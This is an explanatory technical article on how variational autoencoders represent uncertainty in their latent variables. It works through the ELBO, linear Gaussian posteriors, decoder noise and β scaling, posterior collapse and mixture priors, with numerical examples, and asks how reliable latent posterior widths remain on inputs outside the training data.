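# Uncertainty in the latent representations of variational autoencoders, and its reliability outside the training data

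## What a variational autoencoder is and where its uncertainty comes from

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a machine-learning model that compresses data such as images into a few numbers and can turn those numbers back into images. It consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image and outputs a probability distribution over the numbers that could describe it, and the decoder takes one set of these numbers and outputs a probability distribution over images. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) and *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, 2014) introduced the model independently at about the same time. Researchers have since used VAEs to generate images, fill in missing pixels and find simple structure in complicated data.

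The encoder outputs a distribution, which has a width as well as a centre. The width measures uncertainty about a particular quantity under particular assumptions, and both depend on how the VAE is constructed. People often read the width as the model's confidence, expecting it to be narrow for an image the model handles well and wide for one it doesn't. That reading may be right for some inputs.

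### From one code to a distribution over codes

An ordinary autoencoder also has an encoder and a decoder, but each produces one fixed output for each input. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of scanned handwritten digits, is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. The encoder compresses these into, say, two numbers (the code), the decoder expands the code back into 784, and training adjusts both networks until the output resembles the input. If the trained encoder receives a smudge that could be a 4 or a 9, it returns two numbers, just as it does for a clear 4, so a user who sees only the codes cannot tell which image to trust less. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Complementary Latent Health Indicator for Remaining Useful Life* (2025), a paper on predicting when aircraft engines will wear out, treats noise-related uncertainty in such a code as undefined because the code is deterministic.

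The simplest autoencoders, with linear networks, recover the principal components of the data. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) cites an older result that principal component analysis is the limit of a certain probabilistic model as its observation noise goes to zero. Without noise, each image is compatible with exactly one code, so using a single code in effect assumes that the image fully determines the code.

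A VAE drops this assumption by starting with a model of how the images arose. The model first draws a few unobserved quantities, the latent variables z, from a fixed distribution, the prior p(z). This is usually a standard normal, in which each latent variable has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then draws the image x from a second distribution, p(x|z), whose parameters the decoder computes from z. For black-and-white images, the decoder outputs the probability that each of the 784 pixels is white. For greyscale images, it can output a mean and a variance for each pixel.

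Given an image, Bayes' rule weighs the latent values that could have produced it:

p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x), where p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

This distribution is the exact posterior. For a clean 4 it might be a small blob in latent space, and for the smudge a larger one, or two blobs. It is hard to compute because the denominator is an integral over every possible z, which has no closed form when the decoder is a neural network. Rezende and colleagues computed exact posteriors for some MNIST digits, using a model with only two latent variables and a dense grid of points between −5 and 5. With 20 latent variables and 100 grid points along each, the same approach would take 10^40 runs of the decoder. Drawing latent values at random from the prior is little better, since very few such draws in their plots fell where the posterior had appreciable mass.

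The encoder gets around this problem by computing an approximate posterior, q(z|x), normally a Gaussian with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ for each latent variable. Older variational methods ran a separate optimisation for every data point. A VAE instead trains one network for all of them, so a new image needs only one pass through the encoder. However, the μ and σ for that image are whatever the fitted network outputs, and no step in that pass compares them with the exact posterior.

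### The training objective

Ideally, training would adjust the decoder to make log p(x) as large as possible for the training images. Since nobody can compute p(x), training raises a lower bound on it instead. To derive the bound, multiply and divide by q(z|x) inside the integral:

log p(x) = log ∫ p(x, z) dz = log E_q[ p(x, z) / q(z|x) ]

Here E_q means the average over values of z from the encoder's distribution. Jensen's inequality now applies: the logarithm is a concave function, so the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs. (The average of 1 and 9 is 5, whose natural log is 1.61; the average of their logs is only 1.10.) Hence

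log p(x) ≥ E_q[ log p(x, z) − log q(z|x) ]

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Writing p(x, z) as p(x|z) p(z) gives the form that most people use in practice:

ELBO = E_q[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term rewards latent values from which the decoder can reconstruct the image. The second term penalizes any difference between q and the prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The balance between these two terms sets the width of q.

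How much does the bound give away? Factor p(x, z) the other way, as p(z|x) p(x), and the answer drops out:

ELBO = log p(x) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

The gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood equals the divergence of the approximate posterior from the exact one. Kingma and Welling explain in their 2019 introduction that raising the ELBO therefore improves the model of the data and also pulls the encoder towards the exact posterior. This is the best theoretical reason to take σ seriously. But the objective is a sum over training images, with no term for the gap on any other image. Rezende and colleagues found a mild version of this problem with ordinary unseen data. Their encoder could not make accurate inferences for new data points unless they added noise to its inputs and samples during training.

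The gap rarely closes entirely, even on familiar digits. When the same group plotted their encoder's samples over the exact posteriors, the samples were in the right place. A Gaussian with independent dimensions could not reproduce the tilt of posteriors in which the two latent variables were correlated, but a Gaussian with one extra direction of correlation could. Some of the exact posteriors weren't Gaussian.

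Training requires the gradient of the ELBO with respect to the encoder's weights, but one cannot differentiate through a random draw. The reparameterisation trick solves this by drawing ε from a standard normal distribution and setting z = μ + σε. For a given ε, z is a smooth function of μ and σ, so the gradient can be computed. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per image was enough when each training step averaged over about 100 images.

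### One digit, start to finish

Suppose the model has two latent variables and, like the MNIST networks in the 2013 paper, 500 hidden units in each of its two networks. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

1. The 784 pixels of a 4 enter the encoder, which outputs μ = (0.8, −1.2) and σ = (0.1, 0.3).
2. With Gaussians on both sides the penalty has a closed form: half the sum, over latent variables, of μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ². Here that comes to 2.13 + 1.47 = 3.60 nats (units of natural logarithm).
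3. A random draw gives ε = (0.5, −1.0), so z = (0.85, −1.5).
4. The decoder turns z into 784 probabilities. A white pixel to which it gave probability 0.9 costs 0.11 nats, and one to which it gave 0.1 costs 2.30. Say the costs add up to 130.
5. The estimate of the ELBO for this image is −130 − 3.6 = −133.6, and a gradient step changes the weights of both networks so as to raise it.

After training, a user who wants a compressed description of an image keeps μ and σ. The first latent variable's standard deviation has fallen from 1 under the prior to 0.1, so the image appears to have reduced the uncertainty about it tenfold. A 95% interval around its mean of 0.8 would run from about 0.60 to 1.00. People mean intervals like this one when they speak of a VAE's latent uncertainty.

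### Three places where uncertainty can sit

σ is only one of the candidates. *Dense Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), which treats models that label every pixel of an image, lists three sources of spread in the predictions of a latent-variable model, and they carry over directly to the VAE.

The latent posterior represents uncertainty about which z generated an image. Rezende and colleagues illustrated this by hiding part of a digit and having the model fill in the missing pixels repeatedly. The visible pixels were compatible with more than one digit, so a 9 gradually became a 7, and an 8 became a 6.

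The decoder's noise variance is a separate matter. Even with z known exactly, p(x|z) leaves room for the pixels to vary.

The weights are also uncertain. A different sample of training digits would have produced a somewhat different decoder, and a full account would average over all the decoders that are plausible given the data. A standard VAE instead treats its weights as known. Kingma and Welling fitted a single best value for each weight. They derived a version with a distribution over weights in an appendix but left the experiments to future work. Ignoring uncertainty about the weights matters a good deal for inputs unlike the training data. Both σ and the decoder's variance are outputs of networks with fixed weights, and neither contains a term for how many training images were near the input.

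An example with one grey pixel shows how the three combine. Suppose the data leave two decoders equally plausible, and the image leaves two latent values equally plausible. The first decoder gives the pixel a mean brightness of 0.1 or 0.7, depending on z, and the second gives 0.3 or 0.9. Both have noise variance 0.01. The variances add:

| Source of variance | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
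| Decoder noise | the same for both decoders | 0.01 |
| Latent variables | spread of 0.1 and 0.7, or of 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Weights | spread of the two decoders' averages, 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Total | | 0.11 |

A standard VAE has only one decoder, so it gives 0.10 and leaves out the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between the two decoders. That uncertainty is small here, but far from the training data the two decoders might disagree completely, and the VAE would still leave it out.

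Papers differ on whether uncertainty about a VAE's weights should include the encoder's. *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* (2024) counts only the decoder's weights, because it treats the encoder as a tool for inference rather than part of the model. *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components* (2023) samples over the encoder's weights, because its VAE-type encoder does not itself provide a distribution over them. The first position is correct in probability theory, but anyone who takes μ and σ from an encoder also inherits its errors, so an account of latent uncertainty has to include the encoder's weights.

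### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Most of the literature divides uncertainty into two other kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the observation, so more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself, which more training data could reduce. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, helped popularize this distinction in deep learning, using a distribution over weights to capture epistemic uncertainty. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter for physicists, notes that in machine learning epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty about the fitted parameters. Yan, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Uncertainties in Machine Learning for Structural Dynamics*, further divide aleatoric uncertainty into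 a constant kind and a kind that depends on the input.

Of the three places, only the weights have a consistent label, and papers disagree about the other two. The paper on aircraft engines calls the spread of latent samples aleatoric, while *Bayesian Autoencoder for Medical Anomaly Detection* (2025), on brain scans, draws repeated latent samples to estimate epistemic uncertainty and reserves "aleatoric" for the decoder's variance. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) argues that even the decoder's variance is entirely epistemic when every training image is unique, because the decoder uses it to account for its own reconstruction errors. In that paper's experiment, noise added to a rectangular patch of each image appeared as additional variance in all but one of the models.

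The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) gives the example of a die roll, which is random in a coarse model but predictable in one that tracks the die's motion closely enough. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the two terms are used for many distinct quantities. It cites Kendall and Gal's statement that epistemic uncertainty increases for examples outside the data and aleatoric uncertainty does not, and calls its implications misleading. This objection applies to VAEs because the decoder's variance is a network output, and nothing holds it steady outside the training data.

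The definitions are still useful if one applies them case by case. If the decoder is right, the width of the exact posterior for the smudge is aleatoric, because more training digits would not reveal whether the writer meant a 4 or a 9. The difference between that width and the encoder's σ is an approximation error, which neither "aleatoric" nor "epistemic" describes well.

### Calibration and coverage

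We can check any uncertainty estimate, whatever its name, by comparing it with the true values. The coverage of an interval is the share of cases in which it contains the true value. Suppose a model gives 95% intervals for the slant of 200 digits that it did not train on, and someone has measured the real slants. If 190 intervals contain the true slant, coverage is 95%, which matches the stated level. If 150 do, coverage is 75% and the intervals are overconfident. With 200 cases, chance alone typically moves coverage by a percentage point or two, so a count of 187 would still be consistent with correct 95% intervals.

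Intervals can have the right coverage on average and still fail often for some kinds of input. Suppose 180 of the digits are clean and 20 are blurred, and the intervals contain the true value for 178 of the clean digits and 12 of the blurred ones. Overall coverage is 190 out of 200, exactly the intended 95%, but coverage for the blurred digits is only 60%. Haußmann and colleagues stress that the usual coverage test concerns the average over inputs, and that correct coverage at each individual input is a much stronger requirement, which no method can generally meet without further assumptions.

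A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the digits to which it gives an 80% chance of being a 9, about 80% should be 9s. Calibration requires more than correct coverage at one level, since a model's 95% intervals may contain the truth 95% of the time while its 50% intervals contain it 70% of the time. A forecast can have both properties and still be almost useless because its distributions are very wide.

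The uncertainty in a latent variable is hard to test because nobody observes z. A test needs either a latent variable tied to something measurable, such as slant, or artificial data. If we draw z from the prior and decode it into an image, Bayes' rule alone guarantees that 95% regions of the exact posterior will contain the original z 95% of the time on average. This guarantee doesn't cover an encoder's interval for a real photograph, because the encoder only approximates the posterior and the model didn't generate the photograph.

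### What counts as extrapolation

"Outside the training data" can mean at least four things, and a result about one need not hold for another.

The cleanest test outside the training data moves one known factor beyond its training range. Researchers train the model on digits slanted by up to 45 degrees, then test it on digits slanted by 80 degrees. Everything else stays the same, and because the true slant is known, they can check whether the model's uncertainty interval contains it.

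In a corrupted input, by contrast, the digit is ordinary, but blur or noise has destroyed some of the information about it. Even a model that had learned everything about digits should give this input a wider posterior.

The input may also be of a different kind from the training data, such as a photograph of a shoe. No latent value explains it well, but the exact posterior may still be narrow, because Bayes' rule only compares latent values with one another and doesn't allow for the possibility that none of them fits. So even an encoder that approximates the posterior accurately could give the shoe a small σ.

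The last case starts in the latent space, possibly without an input image. Someone picks z = (6, 6), far from the code of any training image, and runs the decoder on it to generate an image.

Yan and colleagues write that models are prone to make predictions with high epistemic uncertainty on data from outside the training distribution. Uncertainty surely should be high there, but according to Haußmann and colleagues, whether the reported number rises depends on the method, since most methods are calibrated only for data from the same source as the training set. One method seems to work for the last of the four cases. *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* trained several decoders with a single encoder on three classes of MNIST digit, and the disagreement among the decoders generally grew with distance from the training codes. This would not help with the shoe if the encoder placed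 it among the codes for 4s, where all the decoders agree.

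## What determines the width of a latent posterior

If the decoder is linear and its noise is Gaussian, Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior in closed form, without an encoder or training. Most of the factors that set the posterior's width in this case also apply to neural-network decoders. Below, σ² is the decoder's noise variance, and "width" is the posterior's standard deviation.

### The linear Gaussian model

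Let z have a standard normal prior, and let each data point, centred on zero, be

x = Wz + noise

where W is a matrix of weights and the noise has variance σ² in every pixel, independently of the other pixels. The log posterior is the sum of −½z'z from the prior and −‖x − Wz‖²/(2σ²) from the likelihood, plus a constant. (A prime marks a transpose.) The terms that are quadratic in z add up to −½z'(I + W'W/σ²)z, where I is the identity matrix. In the log density of any Gaussian, the inverse of the covariance stands in that position, so

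posterior covariance = (I + W'W/σ²)⁻¹

posterior mean = (W'W + σ²I)⁻¹W'x

The inverse covariance, or precision, is the sum of I from the prior and W'W/σ² from the image. The data point x appears in the mean but not in the covariance, so every image gets a posterior of the same width, however unusual the image is. In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) therefore gave their linear VAE a single covariance for all data points and proved that it can still reach the best possible likelihood.

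In a model with one latent variable and one pixel, where w = 2 and σ² = 1, the posterior precision is 1 + 4 = 5, so the variance is 0.2 and the width is 0.447. The posterior mean is 0.8 for an observation of x = 2 and 8 for x = 20. The variance of x is 4 + 1 = 5, so x = 20 is about nine standard deviations from the mean, and a training set drawn from the model would contain nothing like it. But the 95% posterior interval for x = 20 runs from 7.12 to 8.88, exactly as long as the interval for x = 2.

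The calculation is correct. Even an exact posterior need not widen outside the training data, because Bayes' rule assumes that the model is true. If x really is 2z plus unit noise everywhere, then x = 20 constrains z as tightly as x = 2 does. But suppose the real slope drops from 2 to 1 beyond z = 3. The training data would barely show this, since only about one draw in 740 from the prior exceeds 3. Ignoring noise, x = 20 would then correspond to z = 17, far outside the interval.

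### Treating the latent variables as independent

The usual encoder outputs one variance per latent variable and no correlations. To see what this costs, take two latent variables with σ² = 1 and

W'W = [[4, 3.6], [3.6, 4]]

The large off-diagonal entries mean that the two variables change nearly the same pixels in the same way, so an image determines their sum well but their difference poorly. The precision matrix is [[5, 3.6], [3.6, 5]]. Inverting it gives a true posterior variance of 0.415 for each variable and a correlation of −0.72 between them.

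*The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) gives the best independent Gaussian under the divergence that ELBO training minimises. Each variance is one over the matching diagonal entry of the precision matrix, here 1/5 = 0.2. This is the variance z₁ would have if z₂ were known. A nominal 95% interval built from it extends 0.88 to either side of the mean instead of the correct 1.26, and contains the true value in only about 83% of cases. These cases come from the model itself, so unfamiliar data does not cause the shortfall.

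Margossian and Saul prove that for a Gaussian posterior the independent approximation never overstates a variance, and that it understates at least one whenever there are correlations. They also show that if every pair of variables has the same positive correlation ε, each approximate variance falls to 1 − ε times the true one as the number of variables grows, while the divergence per variable goes to zero. Intervals can therefore be much too short even when the bound looks almost tight per latent variable. For non-Gaussian posteriors, they found that the variances shrank on average but not in every component. In *Bend to Mend*, Liu and Li (2025) call the same undercoverage well documented for intervals on model parameters.

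### Training chooses the axes

The 83% figure applies to a fixed decoder. A VAE also learns its decoder during training, and the training objective favors decoders that give less correlated posteriors.

A standard normal prior is unchanged by rotation, so we can rotate the latent space and adjust W to match without changing the distribution over images. In the example above, a 45-degree rotation replaces z₁ and z₂ with their scaled sum and difference. W'W becomes diagonal, with entries 7.6 and 0.4. The posterior variances become 1/8.6 = 0.116 and 1/1.4 = 0.714, the correlation disappears, and the independent Gaussian matches the posterior exactly. The rotation leaves the likelihood unchanged but raises the ELBO by 0.37 nats per image, which was the gap between the approximate and exact posteriors. Gradient ascent on the ELBO will therefore rotate the decoder until its columns are orthogonal.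 Lucas and colleagues prove that at the global optimum of a linear VAE, the columns are the scaled principal components of the data and the encoder's posterior is exact.

At that optimum, each posterior variance is σ²/λ, where λ is the variance of the data along the corresponding principal component. The best σ² is the average variance along the components that the model leaves out, so the width for one latent variable depends on how many others the model has. Suppose the data vary along five directions, with variances 9, 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. With one latent variable, σ² is 1.5 and the width, measured as a standard deviation, is 0.41. Adding a second latent variable to represent the direction with variance 4 reduces σ² to 0.67 and the width of the first to 0.27, even though the data are the same.

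In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) showed that an encoder with independent latent variables also pushes a nonlinear decoder towards local orthogonality around each code. They measured the decoder's distance from orthogonality, which is zero when the columns of its Jacobian are orthogonal. On synthetic data from a linear map, the distance was 0.00. On MNIST it was 1.59, compared with 2.11 for a decoder with random weights and 1.93 for a VAE whose encoder could output correlations. The distance on MNIST was therefore only about a quarter smaller than for the random decoder.

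*Beyond Diagonal Covariance* (Sorrenson, Olischläger and colleagues, 2025) points out that a curved two-dimensional surface always has local coordinates that cross at right angles, but that from three dimensions up this can be impossible. With three or more latent variables, it may therefore be impossible to remove the correlations by changing the latent coordinates. In that case, training produces either intervals that are too narrow or a decoder distorted to suit the encoder.

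### Nonlinear decoders

Near any one code, a smooth decoder is approximately linear. Let J be the matrix of its slopes there, so that each column gives the change in every pixel per unit change in one latent variable. J takes the place of W:

posterior precision ≈ I + J'J/σ²

Sorrenson and colleagues derive this formula by fitting a quadratic to the log posterior at its peak. Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, derive it by finding the covariance that maximises the training objective. A latent variable is uncertain where changing it hardly changes the image. For example, with one latent variable and σ² = 1, a decoder slope of 2 gives a posterior width of 0.447, a slope of 0.5 gives 0.894, and a flat decoder gives 1, the width of the prior.

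The width can now differ between images, but only because their codes differ. The formula omits a term that multiplies the reconstruction error by the curvature of the decoder. Kumar and Poole note that this curvature is almost always zero for networks built from piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs, which are very common. With such a decoder, a large mismatch between an image and its reconstruction does not widen the posterior, so a clean 4 and a photograph of a shoe with the same code would have posteriors of the same width.

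Far from the training codes, the decoder's slopes are a by-product of weights fitted elsewhere. A ReLU decoder consists of finitely many linear pieces, so along a straight line out of the training region its slopes eventually become constant, and so does the posterior width. If the last layer squashes pixel values into the range from 0 to 1, the pixels usually saturate instead, so the slopes fall to zero and the width rises back to 1. Whether the posterior widens with distance may therefore depend on the output layer.

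Kumar and Poole compared the encoder's precision matrices with J'J for a few MNIST test digits and found them close in many cases. For other inputs, an encoder can still produce a posterior that is wider or narrower than J'J implies.

### Decoder noise and β set the scale

Every width in these formulas depends on σ², and many VAEs use an arbitrary value for it. Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020), in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders*, observe that minimising plain squared error amounts to assuming a constant noise variance, usually 1. For pixel values between 0 and 1, a variance of 1 means the noise has a standard deviation equal to the full range from black to white.

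A popular variant, the β-VAE, multiplies the KL term of the ELBO by a weight β. Dividing the whole objective by β restores the KL term's usual weight and changes the decoder's noise variance from σ² to βσ². With unit noise, the variance becomes β. (Rybkin and colleagues give it as β/2 and Kumar and Poole as 1/β, but the equations in both papers lead to β.) If someone sets β = 0.01 and still describes the decoder as having unit noise, the posterior they report is that of a model with noise variance 0.01.

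The table shows the width in the one-pixel example at several noise levels, first with the slope fixed at 2 and then with the slope refitted to data of variance 5.

| Noise variance (or β with unit noise) | Width, slope fixed at 2 | Width, slope refitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.156 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| 4 | 0.707 | 0.894 |
| 6 | 0.775 | 1 |

Small coding choices have the same effect. The ELBO requires sums over pixels and over latent variables, but Rybkin and colleagues found that common implementations average them instead. With 784 pixels and 20 latent variables, averaging both terms multiplies the implied noise variance by about 39. At a slope of 2, this would increase the width from 0.447 to 0.95.

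The σ-VAE learns a single noise variance for all pixels, so the user doesn't have to choose one. The best value is the mean squared reconstruction error, which can be computed at every training step. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the learned variance corresponded to β = 0.006. The best of five hand-picked β values was 0.01, and the σ-VAE reached a better likelihood bound than models using any of the five. If the slopes were equal, the posteriors of well-determined latent variables would be more than ten times as wide in a model with β = 1 as in the σ-VAE.

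Learning σ² makes the width the posterior width of an actual probability model again. It doesn't make that model right. The learned value is an average over the training images, so it mixes pixel noise with the decoder's own errors, and it stays the same for a new image that the decoder reconstructs badly. (A decoder can also output noise that varies with z, which brings difficulties of its own.)

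The width also depends on the assumption that noise is independent between pixels, because W'W adds up the evidence from all of them. If the single pixel in the example is replaced by four identical copies, noise included, and σ² stays at 1, the model treats them as four independent measurements even though they contain no new information. Its precision rises from 5 to 17 and its width falls from 0.447 to 0.243. The nominal 95% interval then covers the true z only about 68% of the time. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph often have similar errors, so the same mechanism can shorten intervals for real images.

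The size of the KL term is not enough to work out the widths either. *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (2026) proves that the same total penalty on the variances can result from many different distributions of variance across the latent variables, and that the choice of reconstruction loss can affect this distribution. For example, two latent variables with widths of 0.447 each have a total variance penalty of 0.81 nats. Two with widths of 1 and 0.28 have the same total penalty, but their average width is 0.64.

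### Posterior collapse

In the last row of the table, the noise variance σ² exceeds the variance of the data. The best slope is then zero, so the decoder's output does not depend on z, and the posterior for every image equals the prior, with mean 0 and width 1. This is called posterior collapse. In a linear VAE, latent variables collapse one at a time, as σ² rises above the variance of the data along each principal component.

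In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the threshold to nonlinear networks. They derive that all the latent variables collapse once σ² exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data covariance, which is the variance along the first principal component. They tested this on 256,000 synthetic points whose largest eigenvalue was 1. The mean variances of all four latent variables reached 1 when σ² reached 1, and stayed at 1 as σ² increased further.

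Although many researchers attribute collapse to the KL term, Lucas and colleagues show that in the linear case the exact likelihood has the same collapsed solutions as the variational objective, so better inference would not remove them. They also trained nonlinear VAEs with 200 latent variables on rescaled MNIST digits, counting a latent variable as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of inputs.

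| Starting σ² | Collapsed, σ² kept fixed | Collapsed, σ² learned | Learned σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 1.32 |
| 1 | 27% | 48% | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 29% | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 23% | 1.19 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 27% | 1.21 |

The share of collapsed variables ranges from 23% to 74% depending on the initialization, even though the learned noise variances are nearly equal. The optimum of the linear model does not predict this variation, and Lucas and colleagues suggest that local optima contribute. *λ-VAE* (2026) describes a related problem, in which width 1 is a stable resting point of training where the gradient from the reconstruction term vanishes. The method moves the resting point to λ^(−1/(λ−1)), which is 0.5 for λ = 2. Using width as a sign that the image was informative would then require a baseline other than 1.

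A width of 1 correctly describes a collapsed variable, because the image provides no information about it. But this width is the same for a sharp digit and an unrecognisable one, and it can dominate an average taken over all the latent variables. Suppose 15 of 20 latent variables have collapsed and the five active ones each have width 0.1. The average width is 0.775. If an image doubles the width of all five active variables, the average rises only to 0.80.

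### What correlated posteriors change

The obvious way to remove the independence assumption is to have the encoder output correlations. Sorrenson and colleagues build a full covariance from the slopes of the encoder and report substantially better likelihoods on image data. *Multivariate Variational Autoencoder* (Yavuz, 2025) uses a construction that needs less computation. The encoder still outputs a vector s with one scale per latent variable. A matrix C, learned once for the whole dataset, then mixes the variables, so the covariance is C diag(s²)C' and only the spread along the columns of C changes between images. This is enough for a linear decoder, whose posterior covariance is the same for every image, but with a nonlinear decoder it restricts how the posterior correlations can vary.

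Yavuz reports that the Multivariate VAE notably improves the calibration of a logistic-regression classifier that predicts an image's class from its latent representation. Calibration is measured by expected calibration error, the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy. The error fell from 0.0247 to 0.0202 on plain MNIST with 256 latent variables, and from 0.081 to 0.025 on rotated digits with two. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it rose at five of the six latent sizes. Over all seven datasets and six sizes, the Multivariate VAE had the lower error in 23 of 42 comparisons, close to the 21 expected by chance. A classifier's calibration can also improve without any interval for z becoming more accurate, and Yavuz does not test those intervals.

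Correlations also make a single latent variable harder to interpret. When the encoder can represent any correlation between latent variables, orthogonal columns no longer improve the objective, so the objective no longer fixes the axes. This may explain why the VAE with a full covariance in the experiments of Rolínek and colleagues ended up further from orthogonality than an ordinary autoencoder. Two training runs could fit the data equally well, both with exact posteriors, and still give different widths for "the first latent variable" of the same image.

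*DE-VAE* (Dennig and Keim, 2025) compares three posterior shapes: a circle with one shared variance, an ellipse aligned with the axes, and an ellipse with any tilt. The encoder learns to reproduce an existing two-dimensional map of the data, with a Gaussian around each point. The more flexible shapes helped little. On motion-sensor recordings, the average error in matching the map fell from 0.525 for circles to 0.404 for tilted ellipses, but results varied between runs by a similar amount. On MNIST, the error rose slightly, from 0.400 to 0.428.

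DE-VAE uses a term that rewards entropy, rather than a KL term to a prior, to keep the Gaussians from shrinking to points. The user sets the term's weight. If the decoder is fixed and approximately linear around the code, the best covariance is proportional to that weight, so quadrupling the weight doubles every width. Dennig and Keim chose the weights by validation loss, using 0.001 for the sensor data and 4 for MNIST. The ellipses can show which points are more uncertain than others on the same map, but their absolute size depends on the weight, so there is no reason to expect a 95% ellipse to have 95% coverage.

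## How the choice of prior shapes the latent distributions

If the prior in the linear Gaussian model has variance τ² instead of 1, the posterior precision for a single latent variable is

1/τ² + w²/σ²

With w = 2 and σ² = 1, the image contributes 4 to the posterior precision (the inverse of the variance), so raising the prior variance from 1 to 4 raises the posterior variance only from 0.2 to 0.235. With w = 0.1, the image contributes 0.01, and the same change raises the posterior variance from 0.99 to 3.85. The prior therefore has little effect on the variance of a latent variable that the image determines well, but almost entirely determines the variance of one that the image barely constrains. The prior also pulls the posterior mean towards its centre. With w = 2 and a prior variance of 1, an image x = 2 is reproduced exactly by z = 1, but the posterior mean is 0.8. Tomczak and Welling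 (2017), in *VAE with a VampPrior*, call the prior an "anchor" for the posterior.

Changing only the scale of the prior has no real effect once the decoder has adjusted. A prior variance of 4 with a decoder slope of 1 gives the same distribution over images as a prior variance of 1 with a decoder slope of 2, and only the units of z differ. The prior's shape does matter, and so does any link it creates between images. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021), a review, separates distributions that can directly replace the standard normal from structured priors that also require a different architecture.

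### The average posterior and its holes

Averaging the encoder's posteriors over all the training images gives the aggregate posterior, q(z). If the model is correct and the encoder is exact, q(z) equals the prior. In the one-pixel example, the posterior means have variance 0.8 across images and each posterior has variance 0.2. These sum to the prior's variance of 1.

Real data often come in clusters. Suppose half of the training images have codes at −0.98 and half at 0.98, all with width 0.2. The aggregate posterior has mean 0 and variance 1, like the prior, but only 0.8% of it lies between −0.5 and 0.5, compared with 38% of the prior. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) calls such regions "holes", likely under the prior but almost never encountered in training. In this example, the decoder has to extrapolate even at z = 0, the most probable value under the prior.

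Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO Surgery*, show how this mismatch enters the training objective. Averaged over N training images, the ELBO is

average reconstruction term − I(n; z) − KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

I(n; z) is the mutual information between an image's index n and its latent value, and it can't exceed log N. The prior appears only in the last term, which is 0.92 nats per image in the two-cluster example. Training can shrink this term by moving the posteriors towards the prior or the prior towards the posteriors. A fixed prior rules out the second option, as *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) points out, so training can only shrink the term by pulling every posterior towards the same uninformative distribution.

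A close match between q(z) and the prior can result from posterior collapse. When the posterior fully collapses, it equals the prior for every sentence, so q(z), the average of these posteriors, also equals the prior. This is consistent with *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022), which found no holes in ordinary VAEs trained on text but did find them in VAEs that used existing remedies for posterior collapse.

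### Mixture priors and the VampPrior

The prior that maximises the ELBO for a given encoder is the aggregate posterior itself. Using it directly would mean summing over every training image at each step, and it could overfit. A cheaper option is a mixture of K Gaussians with learned means and variances. Tomczak and Welling's VampPrior instead builds the mixture from the encoder's own outputs:

p(z) = (1/K) Σ q(z|u_k)

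The u_k are pseudo-inputs, artificial images that training adjusts along with the network weights. With 500 of them, the test log-likelihood of a simple VAE on MNIST rose from −88.56 to −85.57 nats. In a two-layer model, the VampPrior also did better than a mixture-of-Gaussians prior.

A mixture prior can change the posterior widths considerably. If the prior has one component on each of the two clusters above, each with width 0.2, it contributes a precision of 25 near either cluster instead of 1. With a slope of 2 and unit noise, the posterior width for an image in a cluster falls from 0.447 to 0.186. The width falls because the prior now concentrates the codes in tight clusters, not because the image is more informative.

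The narrower width can be misleading for an image between the clusters. At x = 0, the exact posterior has two peaks, at −0.85 and 0.85, and an overall standard deviation of 0.87. An ordinary encoder outputs a single Gaussian, and the Gaussian with the smallest KL divergence from this posterior covers only one peak, with a width of about 0.19. That width leaves out the uncertainty about which cluster the image belongs to.

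In the VampPrior, one network sets the widths of both the posteriors and the prior's components. Stirn, Rajagopal and colleagues (2026) argue in *VampPrior Unleashed* that these two roles conflict, because accurate reconstruction calls for narrow posteriors, while a prior with few components needs those components to be wide to cover the latent space. They gave each component its own trainable covariance and let the encoder set only its mean. They compared this version with the original on MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), in 36 configurations with more than 10 components. The new version had the higher average log-likelihood in all 36, significantly so in 31, and the largest gain was 3.6 nats per image.

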